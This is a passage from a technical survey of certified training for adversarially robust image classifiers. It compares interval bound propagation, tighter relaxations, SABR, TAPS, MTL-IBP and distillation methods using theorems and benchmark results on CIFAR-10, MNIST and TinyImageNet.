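which rises from 0 to 2 between 2.5 and 3.5 and is constant elsewhere. The inner ReLU cuts off everything below the step and the outer one everything above it, so IBP is exact. Start from −1 and put one step in each gap between the nine boxes, alternately up and down. Every step is then constant on every box, and the IBP interval has zero width. This takes 16 ReLUs.

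### The apparent conflict with the convergence theorem

Mirman and colleagues write that the convergence theorem, which was then still under review, and the two approximation theorems "do not explain, and even contradict the provable training gap" seen in practice. This gap is the difference between the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 60% when they wrote, and the best ordinary accuracy, which was above 95%.

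A certified accuracy of 60% on CIFAR-10 test images at a benchmark radius cannot contradict the three theorems, because none of them implies what that accuracy should be. The two approximation theorems show only that a suitable network exists, and they give no useful bound on its size. The convergence theorem does cover training, but it applies only to the training images and at radii around twenty orders of magnitude smaller than those in the benchmarks.

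The convergence theorem is also compatible with the two impossibility theorems, even though it concerns networks with one hidden layer. It guarantees a certificate at the radius used in training, while complete provability requires certificates at every radius up to half the distance between the points. The limit for one hidden layer applies at a single radius, but it requires outputs of exactly −1 and 1, whereas the convergence theorem needs only positive bounds on the margins.

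The alternating points also break the assumption that no two inputs are parallel, since all positive numbers are multiples of one another. Giving each point a second coordinate with the constant value 1 fixes this at small radii, so the radii can be compared directly. For 1,000 alternating points, the limit excludes any α of about 0.002 or more, which corresponds to a radius of about 10⁻⁶ after the points are rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. With the same illustrative values as before, the convergence theorem permits a radius of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. So even for networks with outputs of exactly −1 and 1, the ranges of radii covered by the two theorems would not overlap.

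Mirman and colleagues are right that the positive theorems don't explain the gap in practice. Their own theorems also explain little of it, although they believe otherwise. The three-point theorem doesn't rule out IBP certifying every image at radius ε if images of different classes differ by clearly more than 2ε in some pixel. The limit for one hidden layer doesn't apply to the deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10.

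The three-point theorem does not hold for activations that both fall and rise, such as the absolute value. A single neuron that computes |x| gives 1 − |x| with exact interval bounds, so IBP certifies the three points at every radius below 1. Yet in their preliminary experiments, replacing ReLU with such functions made neither training nor certification easier. They take this as a sign that a more general impossibility theorem exists. It could equally mean that the small loss of radius was never the main obstacle.

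The three-point theorem still limits the claim that certified accuracy reflects true robustness. If a network is completely robust on those three points, its IBP-certified accuracy is lower than its true robust accuracy at some radius below 1, however it was trained. Convergence can close this gap at the training radius, but not at every radius.

The later journal version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), centres on the non-invertibility argument, and its abstract doesn't mention the limit for one hidden layer. The abstract describes a paradox in which every data set can have a robust classifier, but some simple data sets cannot have a provably robust one. The claim is true only with the word "completely" added.

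### What tighter relaxations can express

IBP is the loosest of several bounds that replace each ReLU with simpler constraints. The triangle relaxation tracks how each neuron depends on the input. If a neuron's input v can range from l < 0 to u > 0, it requires only that the ReLU's output be at least 0, at least v, and at most u(v − l)/(u − l). These three lines form the smallest triangle around that part of the ReLU's graph. DeepPoly, which takes less computation, keeps the upper line and only one of the lower two.

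Both methods avoid the three-point problem. For the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on the box [−ε, ε], the upper lines for the two ReLUs are (ε + x)/2 and (ε − x)/2. Their sum is ε because the x terms cancel, so the lower bound on the output is 1 − ε, which is exact. Both methods therefore certify this network at every radius below 1.

Baader, Müller and colleagues asked more generally which piecewise linear functions have a ReLU network with exact bounds on every box. They answered this for functions of one input. For functions of several inputs, they answered it for methods that relax each neuron separately.

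| Method | One input, never decreasing | One input, convex | One input, any shape | Several inputs, convex and never decreasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | not covered |

Multi-neuron relaxations approximate several ReLUs in a layer together, and the results in the last row assume that they approximate all of the layer's ReLUs at once.

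The triangle relaxation also allows more choice in how a network computes a convex function. At each point where the slope changes, the network can use a ReLU that opens to the left or to the right, so a function with 20 such points has 2²⁰ networks of this form. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, but a version of DeepPoly that always uses 0 as the lower line is exact for only one network of a similar form. Baader, Müller and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could therefore find better networks, if researchers can solve the optimisation problems that have so far made such training work less well than training with IBP.

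With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails to bound the maximum of x and y exactly. For example, the network y + ReLU(x − y) computes this maximum. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the relaxation's upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 this bound is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

Every other finite ReLU network has the same problem. The proof takes a region around a point where x = y, small enough that every ReLU either never switches inside it or switches exactly on the line x = y. In that region, the triangle relaxation bounds the whole network no more tightly than it bounds a network with a single ReLU, which has the error just computed. This failure is surprising because the exact answer is easy to find. The maximum never decreases in either input, so its largest value on a box is always at the upper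 corner. Baader, Müller and colleagues conclude that methods which relax one neuron at a time are "fundamentally limited" for functions of several inputs, and that training may need more precise methods, such as multi-neuron relaxations.

This limit also concerns exact bounds on every box. By the approximation theorem, for any δ > 0, some network computes the maximum to within δ and has IBP bounds within δ of the exact bounds.

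## Why does certified training on real images stop short of zero loss?

The approximation theorems show that networks with good interval bounds exist, and the convergence theorem shows that training can find one if the radius is tiny. But IBP training on photographs leaves a large share of the training images uncertified at the radii researchers normally use.

Few papers report certified accuracy on training images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mao and colleagues at radius 2/255, the IBP-certified share of the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening the network kept raising this share, as the theorem suggests, but by smaller and smaller amounts. On test images, doubling the width of the IBP-trained network raised its certified accuracy under MN-BaB only from 55.85% to 56.18%.

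*CTBENCH* allows a rough estimate of the certified loss on the training set. Because published settings often led to overfitting, its training runs penalize large weights enough that results on training and validation images roughly match. At radius 2/255, IBP certified 54% of the test images for the IBP-trained network, so the share of training images should be similar. With about 46% of the images uncertified, the average certified loss is at least 0.32 by the ln 2 inequality. At 8/255, an attack leaves only 35.5% of the test images correctly classified. No sound verifier can certify the other 64.5%, so the average loss is at least 0.45. Training on MNIST at radius 0.1 comes much closer to convergence, with about 98% of test images certified.

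### Exploding bounds and inactive neurons

With the usual initial weights, each layer widens the IBP intervals by a factor of √n/4, where n is the number of inputs per neuron, so the intervals grow quickly with depth. Shi and colleagues plot this growth for a small untrained network whose last three hidden layers have 576, 576 and 43,264 inputs per neuron. By the formula, these layers widen the intervals by factors of 6, 6 and 52, or about 1,900 altogether.

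Wide intervals produce a huge loss, because the loss grows almost linearly once the bound on the margin is well below zero. A bound of −50 gives a loss of at least 50, while a network that gives all ten classes the same score has a certified loss of only ln 10, about 2.3, at any radius. Training can therefore reduce the loss quickly at first by moving towards a constant output. This probably helps explain why IBP training easily diverges or gets stuck at a degenerate solution, as Shi and colleagues report.

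The standard remedy is to start training with a radius of zero and raise it gradually. At radius zero every interval is a single point, so the certified loss equals the ordinary loss. The weights can then adapt to the intervals while they are still narrow. One earlier method for CIFAR-10 used 900 of its 2,000 passes through the data for this phase.

IBP training also tends to switch neurons off. A neuron that is off throughout the box adds no width to the intervals, so switching neurons off is an easy way to tighten the bounds, but it leaves less of the network to tell images apart. Such a neuron also passes no gradient back, so it is hard to turn back on during training. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that 26.2% of the ReLUs were on for unperturbed images in an IBP-trained network, against 36.5% in an adversarially trained one, with both trained on CIFAR-10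 at 2/255.

Shi and colleagues combined three remedies with a short schedule of 160 passes through the data. They used the initial weights described earlier, which keep the intervals from widening. They added batch normalisation to every layer, which rescales each neuron's input to a stable mean and variance and moves the centres of the intervals towards zero, so that fewer neurons are inactive. While the radius was rising, they also penalised wide intervals and an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. They tested combinations of these remedies on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with IBP as the verifier.

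| Components | IBP-certified accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 30.6% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 30.8% |
| Batch normalisation in every layer | 33.0% |
| The same, with the new initial weights | 32.4% |
| The same, with the penalties but the old initial weights | 33.7% |
| All three remedies | 34.4% |

The new initial weights didn't help by themselves. Shi and colleagues suggest that they reduce the variance of the network's outputs, and that this may harm the early phase, when the radius is small and training is close to ordinary training. The full combination cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 20 to 60 compared with earlier methods. But it left almost two thirds of the test images uncertified, so an unstable start explains only part of the shortfall.

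Inactive neurons don't always hurt accuracy either. On MNIST at radius 0.1, *CTBENCH* found fewer active neurons in an MTL-IBP network than in an IBP network, although the MTL-IBP network had higher clean and certified accuracy. At radius 0.3, the MTL-IBP network kept more neurons active. On CIFAR-10, no certified training method kept more neurons active than IBP at the larger radius.

Some schedules also phase in the certified loss. The training loss is κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the certified loss, and κ falls as the radius rises. Shi and colleagues dropped this step. Kaulen and colleagues searched the settings automatically and found that IBP gave better combinations of clean and certified accuracy with more weight on the ordinary loss than recent work had used, often including at the end of training. A run that keeps some of that weight to the end is not minimizing the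 certified loss alone. With κ = 0.5, a total loss of 0.1 means that at most 29% of examples are uncertified, compared with 14% when the whole loss is certified.

### Tighter bounds can make training worse

Tighter bounds often lead to worse networks, even though they should make the certified loss easier to reduce if loose intervals keep it too high. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares five methods of computing bounds, each used for both training and verification. It measures tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius for one ordinarily trained MNIST network, so a larger area means tighter bounds. The last column of the table gives certified accuracy at radius 0.3 for a small convolutional network trained with each method on MNIST.

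| Method | Area under the curve | Continuous loss? | Low sensitivity? | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

CROWN bounds each ReLU with the same lines as DeepPoly, and CROWN-IBP (R) combines CROWN with IBP bounds for the inner layers. DeepZ encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines. hBox uses plain intervals only for ReLUs that can switch within the box.

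hBox certifies every example that IBP certifies on a given network. Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect optimiser, training with a strictly tighter method like this could never give lower certified accuracy. Since hBox does worse in practice, gradient descent must be finding worse weights. They attribute this to the continuity and sensitivity of the loss.

A loss is discontinuous if a tiny change in the weights can make it jump. In one of their examples, the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges over [−1, 1] and w is trainable. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 1, and IBP finds this exactly. CROWN uses zero as its lower line for the ReLU if the neuron's interval extends at least as far below zero as above it, and x + w otherwise. For w up to 0, it uses zero, and its lower bound on the output is 1. As soon as w exceeds 0, CROWN switches to x + w and the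 bound drops from 1 to w.

Suppose we start at w = 0.1 and use gradient steps to raise this bound. The bound there is 0.1 and its slope is 1, so a small step increases w and raises the bound only slightly. Reducing w to 0 would make the bound jump to 1, but the gradient contains no information about that jump.

Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of a small step in the first-layer weights. With IBP, the bound is piecewise linear. With DeepZ and CROWN, the slope of each bounding line is a ratio of bounds from earlier layers. These ratios multiply through the network, so the final bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can be very large. For a network with two hidden layers, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree if every layer has 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets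 stuck.

IBP is the only method in the table without either problem. But the two problems do not explain how the other four methods rank, since CROWN-IBP (R) has both and still beats DeepZ, which has only one.

A more direct test used loosened versions of IBP. One version widened every interval by a constant ω at each end before each ReLU. The others widened it by an amount between 0 and ω that jumped repeatedly as the interval's ends moved, so they were tighter but discontinuous. With ω = 1, certified accuracy on MNIST was 80.0% for the continuous version, 81.8% for the version with the fewest jumps, and 57.0% for the one with the most. With ω = 1.5, the version with the most jumps fell to 11.3%, roughly the share of ones among the digits, so the network had probably learned to give a constant answer. The tighter bounds therefore helped more than a few discontinuities hurt, but many discontinuities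 sharply lowered certified accuracy.

Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter methods. Removing one weakness often made another worse, and none of the modified methods beat IBP.

Lee and colleagues had offered a related explanation in *Loss Landscape Matters* (2021), that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth. Jovanović and colleagues object that its theory assumes Lipschitz continuity, which rules out jumps, so the theory cannot cover hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP (R).

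Balauca and colleagues (2024) tried to solve the problem by averaging the loss over Gaussian noise in the weights, which smooths it. In the example with the jump, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the slope at w = 0.1 from 1 to about −1.6. A gradient step then moves w toward the jump, where the bound is higher. Even so, *CTBENCH* concludes that plain intervals remain the most effective bounds for training.

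### What zero loss would mean for SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP

The most successful recent methods still use intervals, but more sparingly, and combine them with attacks. Each method's way of combining them changes what a loss of zero would prove.

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, trains on the IBP loss over a small part of the allowed box. To choose that part, it runs a PGD attack on the image and places a box of radius λε around the attacked image, where λ is between 0 and 1. It shifts this small box just enough to keep it inside the full one. As λ approaches 0, the method turns into adversarial training.

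Shrinking the input box reduces the looseness more than proportionally. In a trained network, most ReLUs are off at a typical image. They stay off throughout a small box and add no width, but more of them can switch on in a larger box. Müller and colleagues prove that the average width after a ReLU grows faster than the width before it when the centres of the intervals are more often negative than positive. They also observed that the width grows roughly exponentially with the size of the input box across a whole trained network.

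Zero SABR loss would certify only the small box around each attacked training image. Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.05 in one experiment at 2/255. At that setting, the small box for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values has about 10⁻³⁹⁹⁷ of the volume of the full box. The small box contains the worst point the attack found, but a worse one may lie elsewhere in the full box. *CTBENCH* reports that SABR also shrinks the intervals at every ReLU by a constant factor on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. With this shrinking, zero loss wouldn't certify even the small box.

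*TAPS* (2023) divides the network into two parts. It uses IBP to propagate the full input box through the first part, then uses a PGD attack to search the resulting box of intermediate values for the point with the highest loss in the second part. IBP tends to overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack tends to underestimate it, so the errors partly cancel. If the attack always found the worst point, the TAPS loss would be a valid upper bound, because the intermediate box contains every value the first part can produce. A real attack can miss that point, so a TAPS loss of zero does not certify any image.

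The weighted average that MTL-IBP minimises is

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss.

Both losses are non-negative, so if α is above zero and the total reaches zero, the IBP loss is zero too and IBP certifies every training image. For a small positive total, the ln 2 inequality becomes

uncertified share ≤ total loss / (α · ln 2).

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) reports its best results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with α between 0.001 and 0.01. With α = 0.01 and a total loss of 0.1, the inequality's upper limit on the uncertified share is about 1,400%, which is uninformative. The total loss would have to fall below 0.0069 for the limit to drop below 100%, and to 0.00069 for it to reach 10%. With α = 0.5, a total loss of 0.1 limits the uncertified share to 29%.

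De Palma and colleagues also propose CC-IBP, which averages the margins before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the attack loss and the IBP loss. Like MTL-IBP and SABR, both move continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss as a single setting goes from 0 to 1. De Palma and colleagues call such losses expressive and found that they perform similarly after careful tuning.

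But a value near zero implies different things for these losses. If the output weights and bias of the one-input network from the first section are multiplied by 100, its true margin at radius 0.5 is 50 everywhere in the box, while IBP's lower bound is −50.

| Training loss | Value for this example |
|---|---|
| Attack loss | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Exp-IBP, α = 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻²² |
| CC-IBP, α = 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻²² |
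| SABR, λ = 0.2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.01 | 0.5 |
| TAPS, with IBP for the hidden layer | 50 |
| IBP | 50 |

Training with SABR, CC-IBP or Exp-IBP would have almost nothing left to improve on this example, although IBP is far from certifying it. In CC-IBP, a large attacked margin can outweigh a bad interval bound, and in Exp-IBP, a tiny attack loss can do the same. MTL-IBP adds the attack loss and the IBP loss, so a bad interval bound always adds to the total. TAPS gives the same value as IBP because the remaining layer is linear, so the attack easily finds the worst corner of the intermediate box.

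### Why the best methods accept a certified loss above zero

A network with zero certified loss would also classify every unperturbed training image correctly, so clean and certified accuracy on the training set would not conflict. They conflict because training stops far from zero loss, where reducing the IBP loss often reduces clean accuracy too.

Müller and colleagues measured this conflict at 2/255 by comparing the gradient of each training loss with the gradient of the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. The average cosine similarity was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR. A step that lowers the SABR loss therefore helps ordinary accuracy more than an equally long step that lowers the IBP loss.

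Müller and colleagues found that certified loss over the full box was much higher for a SABR-trained network than for an IBP-trained one, even though SABR's own training loss was lower. With MTL-IBP and α = 0.01, leaving every training image just short of certification could add as little as 0.0069 to the total loss, so minimizing that loss puts little pressure on the network to certify them.

These methods can do this because a stronger verifier certifies the network after training. They need intervals in training mainly to keep the network easy enough for that verifier, and a small amount of interval training achieves most of that effect. In Müller and colleagues' comparison at 2/255, IBP intervals over the full box could not rule out switching for 65.5% of the ReLUs after adversarial training, but for only 3.67% after SABR training. Full IBP training reduced this further, to 1.18%, but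 also lowered accuracy considerably.

De Palma and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the best networks were not always those whose training loss came closest to the estimated worst-case loss. They tested SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, training on 80% of the training images and validating on the rest. They could not compute the true worst-case loss, so they estimated it with an upper bound, running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference for 100 validation images. They counted as best the networks with the lowest sum of ordinary loss and estimated worst-case loss. At 2/255, the best networks had a training loss above the estimate, and so above the true worst-case loss. At 8/255, it was below the estimate, so it could have been above or below the true value.

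The best amount of interval training depends on the radius and the verifier. At 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective, De Palma and colleagues got the best results with α around 0.5, so the network has to come much closer to satisfying IBP itself. The newer methods also have less of an advantage at this radius. Kaulen and colleagues found that after thorough tuning, IBP and CROWN-IBP still provided some of the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy at 8/255, while SABR and MTL-IBP provided all of them at 2/255.

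## How closely does certified accuracy follow robustness on test images?

At the usual benchmark radii, training stops with a certified loss well above zero, so the argument from convergence no longer guarantees that certified and true robust accuracy agree, though they may still agree. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so measuring both for the same network on the same images shows the largest possible gap between certified and true robust accuracy.

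*CTBENCH* reports both figures for eight training methods. Earlier papers often compared a new method with numbers copied from older papers, which used different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. *CTBENCH* runs every method in one code library, on the same seven-layer convolutional network, and tunes each method's settings systematically. It also corrects faults in how published code handled batch normalisation. With these changes, the certified accuracy of IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from a published 52.85% to 55.99%. The newer methods also lost much of their lead at large radii. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP's certified error had been 8.15% higher than that of the best newer method, but in *CTBENCH* it was 2.48% higher.

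*CTBENCH* first tries to certify each image with IBP and CROWN-IBP. If both fail, it runs MN-BaB on that image for up to 1,000 seconds. It attacks networks from certified training with a combination of PGD and a search for adversarial examples inside branch and bound, and it attacks adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

Each cell below gives certified accuracy, then attacked accuracy, in per cent. EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training, STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's smaller boxes, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

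| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MNIST, 0.3 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | about 0 to 72.41 | about 0 to 35.93 | about 0 to 93.83 | about 0 to 33.16 |
| EDAC | about 0 to 72.42 | about 0 to 42.48 | about 0 to 95.02 | about 0 to 33.16 |
| IBP | 55.99 to 56.10 | 35.28 to 35.48 | 93.80 to 94.30 | 19.82 to 19.84 |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11 to 57.28 | 32.59 to 32.77 | 93.90 to 94.29 | 22.14 to 22.31 |
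| SABR | 63.61 to 65.56 | 35.34 to 36.11 | 93.68 to 94.46 | 20.96 to 21.16 |
| TAPS | 61.27 to 62.62 | 35.25 to 35.69 | 93.95 to 94.66 | 21.58 to 21.71 |
| STAPS | 64.21 to 66.09 | 35.11 to 35.54 | 93.64 to 94.36 | 22.31 to 22.57 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41 to 67.69 | 35.41 to 36.02 | 93.90 to 94.55 | 27.73 to 28.49 |

For the IBP-trained network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two figures differ by 0.11 percentage points, or 11 of the 10,000 test images. They agree closely because almost every image that the verifier fails to certify has an adversarial example. Only about 1% of this network's ReLUs can switch between active and inactive within the perturbation box, so branch and bound has few cases to check and nearly always reaches an answer. Convergence cannot explain the agreement, because this network's certified loss is far from zero.

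The MTL-IBP network leaves 328 images undecided, about 9% of those it fails to certify, compared with 0.25% for the IBP network. The MTL-IBP network is still the more robust of the two, as the earlier comparison showed, so a narrow interval does not indicate that a network is robust.

For the PGD-trained network at 2/255, the interval runs from about 0 to 72.41%, which gives almost no information. The lower end is rough because it comes from only ten images. Even if the verifier could certify 26% of all the images, it would fail on all ten images in a random sample about 5% of the time. De Palma tested adversarially trained networks with the same architecture on a larger sample, the first 500 test images, allowing up to 600 seconds per image. Certified accuracy was 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and zero at 8/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet. Adversarially trained networks can therefore sometimes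 be certified, at least at the smallest radius.

### Ranking networks by certified accuracy

One network is certainly more robust than another on the test images if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's attacked accuracy. The six networks from certified training form 15 pairs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this criterion is enough to rank 12 of them, leaving only the order of SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP open. It is enough to rank 14 pairs on TinyImageNet, but only five on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all involving CROWN-IBP, and none on MNIST at 0.3.

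Certified accuracy can therefore rank these networks when they differ by several percentage points. At the larger radii they usually differ by only a few tenths of a point, and with gaps that small, the order by true robust accuracy could easily be different.

Adding adversarially trained networks makes the ranking much less reliable. At 2/255, the PGD network has the lowest certified accuracy but is practically tied with EDAC for the highest attacked accuracy. Its interval contains those of all six networks from certified training, so the rule cannot rank it above or below any of them.

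On MNIST at 0.3, the rule does show that the TAPS network is more robust than the PGD network on these images, because its certified accuracy of 93.95% is higher than the PGD network's attacked accuracy of 93.83%. The rule does not show that the TAPS network is more robust than EDAC, whose attacked accuracy is 95.02%.

*CTBENCH* notes that SABR also has higher attacked accuracy than PGD training at 8/255 (36.11% vs. 35.93%). But this PGD network seems weak for an adversarially trained one, since the one De Palma used at this radius had the same architecture and an attacked accuracy of 41.62%.

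The results also depend on tuning, so a ranking of networks does not establish a ranking of training methods. On TinyImageNet, the SABR network in *CTBENCH* has lower certified accuracy than the CROWN-IBP network. Kaulen and colleagues searched a wider range of settings and reached 28.86% with SABR, almost eight points more than in *CTBENCH*, but CROWN-IBP hardly improved and reached 22.20%.

### Does certified training make networks less robust?

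Adversarial training usually gives higher accuracy under attack than certified training does. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial training with four older certified methods: IBP, a faster version of IBP by Shi and colleagues, CROWN-IBP, and COAP, which trains with DeepZ bounds. The paper measures robustness with AutoAttack, both for perturbations within the box and for those of limited Euclidean length.

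On CIFAR-10, the best certified method had up to 15 points lower attacked accuracy than adversarial training and up to 25 points lower clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the differences were up to 20 points in attacked accuracy and up to 35 points in clean accuracy. The exception was MNIST with box perturbations, where the best certified method had the higher attacked accuracy.

Newer methods have removed much of this difference. In *CTBENCH*, the IBP network's attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 16.3 points below the PGD network's, but the MTL-IBP network's is only 4.7 points below. On TinyImageNet, the gaps are 13.3 and 4.7 points.

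De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the difference to ReLUs that might switch on or off within the set of allowed perturbations, where the bounds are loosest. If the bounds are loose enough, the enlarged set they describe can extend past the best possible decision boundary. Training then penalises the network for errors that no allowed perturbation can cause, which pushes it away from a good solution.

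To test this, De Bartolomeis and colleagues trained small networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, where they could control the distance between the classes. The disadvantage of certified training grew when the perturbation radius was larger, when the spheres were closer together, and when the allowed perturbations pointed more directly towards the other class. Each of these changes also increased the number of ReLUs that could switch during training. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is correlational because, as they acknowledge, nobody can change the number of such ReLUs while keeping everything else fixed.

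One objection to the whole comparison is that accuracy under attack does not guarantee robustness. De Bartolomeis and colleagues themselves warn that tests such as AutoAttack may substantially underestimate the true error. In principle, the PGD network in *CTBENCH* could therefore be less robust than any of the certified ones.

One of their experiments largely avoids this problem. They allowed perturbations only along a limited number of random directions, so a search along each line could find the worst perturbation. Certified training still did worse than adversarial training, by up to 45 points on the spheres and up to 5 points on CIFAR-10. Weak attacks cannot explain the difference in this restricted setting. For the full box, the best adversarially trained networks are probably more robust, but this is unproven.

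The disadvantage also depends on the training setup. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that De Bartolomeis and colleagues used different schedules and optimisers for different methods. In their own experiments on CIFAR-10, with shallower networks and longer training, pure IBP training had higher accuracy under attack than ten-step PGD training at large radii.

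They also added interval bounds to training against single-step attacks. A suitable amount prevented catastrophic overfitting, and at radius 24/255 the resulting network withstood AutoAttack better than one trained with five-step PGD. But when they tuned a method for certified accuracy instead, accuracy under attack could fall considerably. The settings that produce the best certificates may therefore not produce the most robust network.

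### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

Two methods from 2026 try to combine the strengths of both kinds of training through distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to imitate an existing one (the teacher). Both use an adversarially trained teacher that verifiers can rarely certify.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, uses the CC-IBP loss plus a term that pulls the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. The table gives averages over six training runs, with branch and bound as the verifier and AutoAttack as the attack.

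| Data and radius | CC-IBP: certified | CC-IBP: attacked | CC-Dist: certified | CC-Dist: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 63.51% | 69.03% | 64.43% | 70.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.89% | 36.06% | 35.05% | 36.40% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.45% | 30.00% | 27.61% | 32.30% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 13.56% | 16.75% | 14.12% | 18.35% |

Distillation raised both certified and attacked accuracy in every row, although the gains at 8/255 are within the margin of error. It brought the students' attacked accuracy closer to their teachers', which was 73.26% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. But attacked accuracy rose more than certified accuracy in every row, which widened the interval that contains true robust accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the interval grew from 3.6 to 4.7 points. If attacked accuracy is close to true robust accuracy, certified accuracy rose only about half as much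 as true robust accuracy on that dataset.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, attacks the student and trains it to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the original. The rest of the objective is an ordinary IBP loss on the student. When they left out the IBP loss and had the student imitate the teacher on unperturbed images only, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was slightly higher than the teacher's, but attacked accuracy fell from 72.41% to 30.72%.

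On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.08% and an attacked accuracy of 68.39%. On TinyImageNet, it reached 28.19% and 31.14%. Melis and colleagues then trained both distillation methods with the same teacher, settings and verifier.

| Data and radius | AD-CERT: certified | AD-CERT: attacked | CC-Dist: certified | CC-Dist: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.20% | 68.38% | 59.80% | 69.97% |
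| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.60% | 36.46% | 34.55% | 35.69% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.68% | 30.68% | 23.57% | 32.66% |

In the first and third rows, AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy and CC-Dist has higher attacked accuracy. The intervals overlap in all three rows, so none of these comparisons shows which network is more robust.

Melis and colleagues ran both AD-CERT and CC-Dist with settings chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that further tuning could help CC-Dist. De Palma's own runs suggest the same. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy was 64.43% in De Palma's paper and 59.80% in Melis's, while its attacked accuracy was nearly the same, at 70.62% and 69.97%. The change in training setup probably made the network harder to verify without making it much less robust, though the two papers also used different verifiers.

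The same thing happens when only one setting of a method varies. As Melis and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the IBP loss on TinyImageNet, clean and attacked accuracy rose. Certified accuracy rose with them at first, then dropped sharply while attacked accuracy kept rising. *CTBENCH* found a similar peak in certified accuracy for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP. Higher certified accuracy goes with higher attacked accuracy on one side of the peak and with lower attacked accuracy on the other.

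At 8/255, neither distillation method makes much difference. The networks' certified accuracy is about 35% and their attacked accuracy is below 37%, so they cannot be much more robust than their certified accuracy. Better results are possible with a different architecture. Melis and colleagues cite a certified accuracy of 40.39% for SortNet, a network without ReLUs whose design limits how fast its outputs can change. That is higher than the attacked accuracy of any network from certified training in the tables above.

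### From training images to test images

Wang and colleagues' theorem concerns the training images, where zero certified error means that certified and true robust accuracy are equal. On new images, both accuracies fall if the network is fragile, but certified accuracy falls below true robust accuracy if the network is robust and the bounds are loose.

A small variation on the one-input network shows how the second problem can arise. Let

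f(x) = 0.5 + 10·ReLU(x − 1) − 10·ReLU(x − 1),

where a positive output is correct, and let the radius be 0.1. The output is 0.5 everywhere. Around a training input of 0, both ReLUs are off and the IBP bound is exactly 0.5. Around a new input of 2, both ReLUs range from 0.9 to 1.1, and the IBP bound is 0.5 + 9 − 11 = −1.5. IBP therefore certifies the training input and fails on the new one, although the network is equally robust on both. Training on the first input would never correct this, because ReLUs that are off pass back no gradient.

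For IBP-trained networks on real images, the first problem matters much more, at least with MN-BaB as the verifier. At 2/255, the gap between certified accuracy and robustness on test images is at most 0.11 points, while 44% of the images have known adversarial examples. Certified accuracy still measures robustness accurately on new images, but the networks are less robust there than on a training set with zero certified error.

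A lower loss on the training images does not necessarily mean higher certified accuracy on test images. *CTBENCH* penalises large weights to limit the overfitting described earlier, which restricts how closely the network can fit the training images. For IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a weak penalty raised certified accuracy on test images from 55.45% to 55.99%, but a penalty five times as strong lowered it to 54.11%. At 8/255, where even the training images are hard to fit, the weak penalty lowered certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%.

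### Tuning on the test images

Published certified accuracies also tend to be higher than certified accuracy on new images, because researchers commonly choose the training settings that do best on the test set. Each certificate remains valid, but the Hoeffding bound mentioned earlier no longer applies.

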